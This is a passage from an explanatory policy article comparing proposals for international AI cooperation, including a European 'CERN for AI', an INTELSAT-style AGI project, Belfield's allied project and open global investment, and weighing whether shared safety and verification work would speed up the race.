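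| Cost | €30 billion to €35 billion over three years | Perhaps trillions of dollars | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

The European plan comes from a think tank, the International Center for Future Generations (CFG). Its *CERN for AI* proposes making trustworthy AI the laboratory's central mission and funding several approaches to it at once. CFG's later *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that the project would need about 200,000 advanced Nvidia chips on at most five sites. The budget works out at €10 billion to €12 billion a year, a small fraction of what Amazon alone planned to spend in 2026. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of such a laboratory, but critics in Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* say the Commission's actual projects fall far short of it.

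Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the most detailed plan, for a project modeled on the satellite organization INTELSAT. The plan is one researcher's tentative design, and he expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the training.

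The United States could win most votes alone, but major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. For those, it would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders. The founders would together hold 67 percent of the shares, just enough to pass major decisions even if every later member objected. To stop the United States from taking over, the project would put half its data centers in other countries, give each founder's leaders a switch to shut down the computers, and split each encrypted model among the founders.

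China could join, but not as a founder. The plan leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make Chinese membership more likely. Countries that stayed out would get cheap access to the project's AI and a share of the profits if they stopped training frontier models, but would lose AI-related trade with the members if they continued. Beijing would probably see this as a repeat of the Baruch Plan, since it would have to give up its own program and rely on one that Washington controlled.

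Belfield's allied project would give the United States even more control. He models it on the F-35 fighter program, in which allies pay different amounts and get different levels of access. The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. Allies could object or leave but would have no formal votes. Belfield ranks this plan above purely private and purely national projects on five of seven measures, including safety and legitimacy, and below both on feasibility.

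### Is AI too strategic to share?

Belfield rejects a joint American and Chinese project as "neither feasible nor desirable". He thinks CERN, ITER and the International Space Station could include rivals because they were mainly scientific and had little military use. Large AI computing clusters, by contrast, are strategic assets. The computers that train a model to do research can also train one to attack networks, and the risk of espionage is high.

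He somewhat understates the military side of the space station, since American officials spent much of 1993 worrying about Russian missile technology. But the station's partners shared modules and crews without either country having to explain how its rockets worked. Partners in a frontier AI cluster couldn't keep the valuable knowledge separate in this way, because it is in the model they would be building together.

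Forethought replied to this kind of objection in its earlier study of INTELSAT. Communications satellites were also strategically important, and the United States shared them for that reason, to gain influence in developing countries before the Soviet Union did. This is good evidence that a leading country may share a strategic technology with its allies, but not that it would share one with its main rival. Forethought accepts that military uses make AI harder to share and suggests giving a small group of founders full access to the technology and an outer group less.

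Another reply is that leaving China out has its own dangers. Forethought grants that including it could reduce racing and the risk of war. Belfield hopes an allied project could give China some of the same reassurance without including it. Its members would have to tell one another when a large training run was starting and what the safety tests found, and they could pass some of this on to Beijing. A secret attack would also be harder to prepare with several governments watching. This is plausible, but China would still face a richer coalition that controlled the supply of advanced chips.

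Supporters of private ownership would avoid a joint laboratory. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that develop AI, under rules set by the companies' home governments. The paper presents this as more practical than copying CERN or INTELSAT, especially if human-level AI arrives soon. The arrangement would spread profits more easily than power, because a foreign shareholder could not stop a government from taking over a company in a crisis.

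A smaller shared cluster, used only for safety research, would avoid part of Belfield's objection. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that it could also be used to test verification equipment. But they rate infrastructure as harder to share than verification methods, partly because the partners would still have to stop one another from using the cluster to build something dangerous.

### Could safety work speed up the race?

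Critics of shared safety research worry that it will bring dangerous AI sooner. Some safety techniques make models more useful, as training on human feedback did. Safety work can also make governments and companies willing to use systems they would otherwise hold back. Suppose each of 10 powerful systems has a 2 percent chance of causing a serious accident in a year. The expected number of accidents is 0.2 a year. If better safety methods halve the risk from each system but persuade companies to run 30 of them, the number rises to 0.3.

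The charge is strongest against the largest projects. Forethought's INTELSAT plan would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt, and its author acknowledges that this would speed up AI. He accepts this because a project with a clear lead could slow down or pause at critical moments. That is risky, because the larger training runs would come first and the pause would depend on governments choosing to give up some of their lead. China might also respond to an allied monopoly by spending more.

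The charge applies much less to verification. Knowing how much computing power a rival has used does not help anyone train a better model, and it may remove a reason to hurry. Baker and colleagues note that American and Chinese lawmakers have both backed away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind. Each country would have less to fear from its own rules if it could see the other following similar ones. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect an unrestrained race to lower safety standards, so they want cooperation to begin before one is fully underway.

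Evaluations fall between research that is safe to share and research that is too risky to share. If rivals share a warning that models can do something dangerous, both governments may add safeguards, or both militaries may decide that the ability is worth having. Exchanging pass-or-fail results gives the militaries less to build on than exchanging the evaluation methods.

### The options by level of cooperation

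| Level of cooperation | Options, from less to more demanding | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data exchange | Joint reviews of published evidence; warnings through the incident channel | Deciding what to report |
| Coordinated national programs | Common definitions and protocols; separate tests under agreed rules | Believing the other side's results |
| Joint project | Developing verification equipment; testing a closed model together | Preventing leaks |
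| Common institution | An inspection agency; a safety research cluster; a jointly owned frontier AI project | Agreeing on who controls it |

The two lowest levels don't require shared laws. Daniel Castro of ITIF, an American technology think tank, argues that the United States and China could report incidents and test models for weaknesses without first aligning their regulations. An inspection agency would require far more legal agreement. Belfield has proposed one modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with access to advanced chips as the reward for joining.

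Sharing that needs little cooperation can be riskier than sharing that needs more. Two governments could exchange testing techniques by email, but one might gain a real advantage from what it read. Developing verification equipment together carries less of that risk but would take a joint project. The United States and China could start smaller, with each publishing a design for a sensor or network tap and inviting the other's engineers to defeat it. Neither would have to open a data center to the other, and each would learn whether its rival could fool the device before any treaty depended on it.
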